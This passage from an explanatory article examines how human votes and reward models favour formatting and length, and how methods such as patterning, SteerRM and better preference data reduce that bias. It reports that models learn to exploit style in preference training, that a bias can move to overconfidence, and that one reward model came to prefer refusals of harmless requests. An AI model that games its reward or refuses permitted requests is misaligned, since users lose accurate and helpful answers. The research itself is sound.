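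The association with bold text was much stronger when people voted after one question (30% higher odds) than after a longer conversation (7%). Voters who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on appearance, but people chose whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The association was strongest in politics (64%), law (44%) and health (36%). Voters may find errors hard to spot in these subjects, but the study did not measure whether they noticed any.

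The results from English-language votes are less consistent. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then collected visitors' votes on the models' answers. The agents then used the votes to train their models further, and visitors compared the new versions. The table uses the published coefficients to show how the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation. Each feature is measured relative to its total in both answers.

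| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18% | +48% |
| List items | +3% | +34% | +25% |
| Headings | +2% | −1% | +12% |
| Bold text | +2% | +25% | −1% |

In the much larger Chatbot Arena data, formatting hardly mattered after controlling for length, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports similar figures from a later analysis. The RSI Arena estimates come from 795 and 1,096 votes, and only the effect of lists was clearly above zero in both stages. The association with bold text disappeared in the second stage, so a single estimate from a few hundred votes is a poor guide to what raters like.

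The second stage also shows how developers can use such votes. Each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own model, with no hint about what voters preferred. The agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its model's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. The model's rating rose by 172 points relative to a fixed reference model, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. The median for GPT-6 Astra's model fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model kept its rank.

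Across the ten models, changes in voters' ratings were not clearly related to changes in scores on ability tests (rank correlation −0.19). Huang and colleagues tracked the length of the new answers but not their use of markdown, so the experiment does not show whether the agents learned to format more.

Some public rankings now adjust for style. LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for length, headings, bold text and lists, and the adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025. The ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also accounts for length and markdown. These adjustments change the ranking but not the votes, so training directly on the votes would still pass on any style preference they contain to the model.

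### How models format now

Some models format much less than others, so not every developer has amplified the same preference to the limit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold phrases. GPT-4.1 used 6.3 per 1,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.2. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.0, and GPT-5.4 used none. Essays call for little formatting, so these models may still use a lot of it in other answers.

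Training after the initial stage can also reduce formatting. In ten essays, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words, while the instruction-tuned version produced 5 in about 9,200. Freeburg attributes the drop to training on human feedback, but the comparison covers everything Meta did between the two versions.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models, each of which answered 279 open-ended questions 30 times. They scored how similar different models' answers were on a scale where 0 means as different as answers picked at random and 1 means as similar as two answers from the same model. The score was 0.70 for use of lists, 0.36 for bold and italic text, and 0.24 for headings. Most of the models therefore agree fairly well on when to use a list but differ more in how they use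 headings and emphasis.

Some of those habits start before raters are involved. In the two training processes that Qiu and colleagues followed, the differences between models first appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then strengthened some differences and weakened others. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that models fine-tuned on another model's answers pick up its recognizable style. A developer who uses heavily formatted examples can therefore give a model the habit before any rater compares its answers.

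## Removing the liking for formatting: does error detection improve?

Preference training amplifies any bonus that a reward model gives to formatting, so an obvious remedy is to remove the bonus. Removing it also gives some evidence on whether formatting hides errors. If a reward model misses errors because it favors elaborate answers, it should catch more errors once the bonus is gone. If the style merely outweighed the errors, the model should stop favoring elaborate answers but be no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

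In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model with 9 billion parameters to rely less on style. On RM-Bench, the retrained model chose the correct answer over a more elaborately styled wrong one 56.6% of the time, up from 42.4%. Its accuracy hardly changed when both answers had the same style. RM-Bench varies formatting (along with length) and keeps errors roughly fixed, but the experiment does not measure error detection directly.

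### How patterning works

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 preference pairs published by the company Skywork. Their method, called patterning, keeps all the pairs and changes only how much each one counts in training.

They began by estimating how each pair affects the model's performance on RM-Bench. The measure is the *loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, so a lower loss is better. They sampled 400 slightly altered versions of the trained model, with small random changes to the parameters that still fitted the training data. They then compared the versions' losses on each training pair with their losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, in which the more elaborate answer is the correct one, neither, or the wrong one. For Hard, the formula is

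influence of a pair = −covariance(loss on Hard, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the versions that do better on a pair also tend to do better on Hard, the pair's influence is negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard.

Next, they set a target of +2 for the loss on Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. They wanted a worse result on Easy because a model that follows style gets some of those comparisons right for the wrong reason. Many sets of weights would produce this change, so they solved for the smallest adjustments (by sum of squares) and calculated

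weight of a pair = 1 + α × adjustment

where α sets the strength of the change. They chose the target and α by trying several combinations.

Finally, they retrained the model from the start with the new weights. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and dropped the minus sign, so the model learned the opposite of the original label.

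### A smaller bonus and the same accuracy

The table gives averages over five training runs. The last two columns show the fitted values from the same simple model as before, in which *m* is the correct answer's average lead and *b* is a constant bonus for the more elaborate style.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | *m* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
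| Patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The style bonus fell by about two-thirds. Scores rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, so the overall average barely changed.

Accuracy on Normal fell by 1.5 points, but the safety questions account for nearly all of that. Without them, the average was 62.0% before patterning and 61.9% after. The target also included a lower loss on Normal, so aiming only at style does not explain the lack of improvement. Patterning reduced the model's liking for formatting but left it about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

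The results differ greatly between kinds of question:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% | 0.92 → 0.00 |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% | 1.00 → 0.56 |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 0.25 → −0.71 |
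| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% | 0.56 → −0.59 |

The chat row is the most informative because its wrong answers contain planted factual errors. After patterning, the average style bonus in chat disappeared and accuracy on Hard more than doubled, but accuracy in comparing answers of the same style rose by only 1.1 points (standard error 0.8). Patterning changed nothing in code.

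### Why the model began to prefer refusals

When a request sounds alarming but is harmless, the correct answer is the one that helps rather than refuses. On these requests, Patterning turned the model's bonus for elaborate answers into a penalty, and the model's accuracy on Easy fell by 44 points.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs got an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had their labels swapped, so the model was learning to prefer some refusals that the original labels had rejected. When the researchers set these pairs' weights back to 1 and retrained, accuracy on Easy recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard was slightly larger than before.

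The weights seem to have depended more on length than on formatting. Pairs with a longer preferred answer tended to get less weight (a correlation of −0.23). Pairs whose preferred answer had more bullets or headings also tended to get slightly less, but this tendency almost disappeared among pairs of similar length.

Weighting by length alone worked less well than Patterning, at least in the one version that Wang and colleagues tried. The model scored 46.3% on Easy, 66.7% on Normal and 72.0% on Hard, so it now favored the plainer answer. Its score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.4 points under Patterning.

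A second version of the target set separate goals for the five kinds of question. Accuracy was 82.0% on Easy, 71.2% on Normal and 52.6% on Hard, and the style bonus fell to 0.43. Accuracy on the alarming but harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points on Easy. The finer target did better on the benchmark it was built from but worse on RewardBench 2, where the score fell by 4.3 points.

Estimating the influences took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but other models can reuse the weights. Reusing the first target's weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, and lowered accuracy on Normal by 1.3 points for both. The weights barely helped Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6.

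### Missed or outweighed?

For the Gemma models, these results favor the view that the liking for style outweighed errors the models had noticed. If the liking had instead kept the models from noticing errors, removing it should have raised accuracy on pairs where both answers are long and formatted. Normal accuracy includes those pairs, and it did not improve.

Comparing the two targets in chat supports this reading. The first target removed the whole style bonus and raised Normal by 1.1 points, while the second lowered the bonus only from 0.92 to 0.70 but raised Normal by 4.5 points. If the liking for style had been hiding errors, the larger reduction should have brought the larger gain. However, the 4.5-point rise is the largest of several changes, so some of it may be luck.

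None of this rules out masking, because Normal accuracy averages three styles and only one has markdown. A 95% interval for the change in chat runs from about −1 to +3 points, so accuracy on the markdown pairs could have risen by as much as 10 points if the other two styles stayed the same. A loss on the concise pairs could also offset a gain on the markdown pairs.

RM-Bench also changes length and markdown together, so an average style bonus of zero can result from a penalty for length cancelling a remaining bonus for markdown. Something like this probably happened in chat. If style no longer mattered for any pair, accuracy on Easy and Hard should have matched the 74.3% on Normal, but both were about 66%. The model was still adding or subtracting points for style, and these averaged out to zero.

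Masking might also be unrelated to the liking for formatting, for instance if errors are harder to detect in longer answers. Patterning would then remove the liking but not the masking, and accuracy on Normal would stay the same.

### Switching off the model's response to markdown

*SteerRM* describes a more specific intervention that targets markdown and needs no retraining. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown, then delete the markup to make plain versions with the same words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that were most consistently stronger for the markdown versions. One of these responds to the double asterisks around bold text. SteerRM switches off the top ten features when the reward model scores an answer.

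The researchers tried this on six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Average change | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |

For Skywork's 2024 reward model, these changes shrink the style bonus from about 0.64 to 0.41. Some bonus should remain because SteerRM does not target length. Normal accuracy fell slightly in all six models, so again there is no sign that weakening their response to markdown helped them detect hidden errors.

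SteerRM replaces part of the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Even with no features switched off, reconstruction at the layers used shifted reward scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. This could reduce accuracy somewhat and mask a small gain in detecting errors.

A high Hard score alone does not show that a model detects errors better. The researchers also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference in activity between markdown and plain answers. Skywork's accuracy on Hard rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, compared with 56.5% under SteerRM. But its accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and 54.0% on Normal, because the model now heavily penalized elaborate answers and barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

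Switching off features chosen for one model can also harm another. Switching off Skywork's features in Tulu 3, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, raised its Hard score by 28.4 points but lowered its Normal score by 10.4. The researchers suggest that Tulu may use some of the same features to judge clarity or structure.

### Training on better preferences

Better data can reduce both problems at once. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators first checked a small set. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run any code. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the researchers looked for new pairs like those their current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, they filtered the remaining pairs automatically.

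The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. An experimental version, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 93.5% on Hard, the record reported earlier. Its style bonus is about the same as the patterned Gemma model's, but it scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones by 1.79 on average, compared with 0.43 for the Gemma model. The gap between their Hard scores therefore comes mostly from better error detection.

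Quantity alone did not produce this improvement, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no gain over the first small dataset. In a separate comparison on one round of data, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average score across several benchmarks by 0.4 points. When annotators also had guidelines, search engines and other tools, they raised it by 3.2 points. Annotators probably miss many errors because they have no way to check for them, and plainer formatting would not help with those.

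The data don't fully explain the higher scores, either. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, scored only 85.7% on Normal and 70.1% on Hard after training on the same 26 million pairs. Curation also changed the labels, the subjects and the number of pairs together, so we can't tell from the higher scores whether the older models missed errors because of formatting or would have missed them in any style.

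### When removing the bonus does harm

Style can be a useful clue if better answers also tend to be more elaborate. Let s be the share of comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, leaving out those where the styles match. Patterning gains 14.2 points on that share and loses 14.0 on the rest, so it raises accuracy only if

14.2s > 14.0(1 − s)

or when s is above about 50%. The second target breaks even at about 35% and SteerRM at about 41%. In RM-Bench the share is exactly half. Ordinary preference data may have a much lower share, in which case removing the bonus would make the reward model less accurate.

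A developer might still accept that loss. During preference training, a language model can add headings and bullets without improving its answers, so formatting soon stops being the useful clue to quality that it was in the original data. The reward model's accuracy on existing answers therefore understates the benefit of removing the bonus for formatting.

But formatting also helps readers. Lorch and colleagues (2013) cite experiments in which headings gave readers a more complete and accurate picture of a text's topics and how they fit together. Those experiments tested understanding and memory, not the ability to spot false statements, but they are a reason not to aim for a formatting bonus of zero. A reward model that penalized headings would train language models to write long answers that are harder to follow.

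### When the benchmark is also the target

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the result, so part of the gain may be specific to its questions. They acknowledge this and say they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target. SteerRM's results suggest that such overlap can increase the measured gain. Its gain on Hard for the Skywork model rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points when the researchers picked the features using answers from RM-Bench instead of the GPT-4.1 mini answers.

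*BiasReducer* (2026) tests a newer method on Hard and on two other collections, including 1,000 pairs in which human voters preferred the answer with the less elaborate style. Human votes are a useful second check, but a reward model that merely penalized formatting would also do well on those pairs.

A reward model can also lose one bias and keep others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five strong reward models, including some from the second Skywork series, were still biased toward features such as length and overconfidence. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model often favors answers with redundant spacing or made-up content, despite its high scores on RM-Bench.

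Even a perfect benchmark score would not show what happens in preference training. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. In its main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a second-generation Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model with their patterned reward model, so it is unknown whether that training would make answers more accurate or only shorter and plainer.
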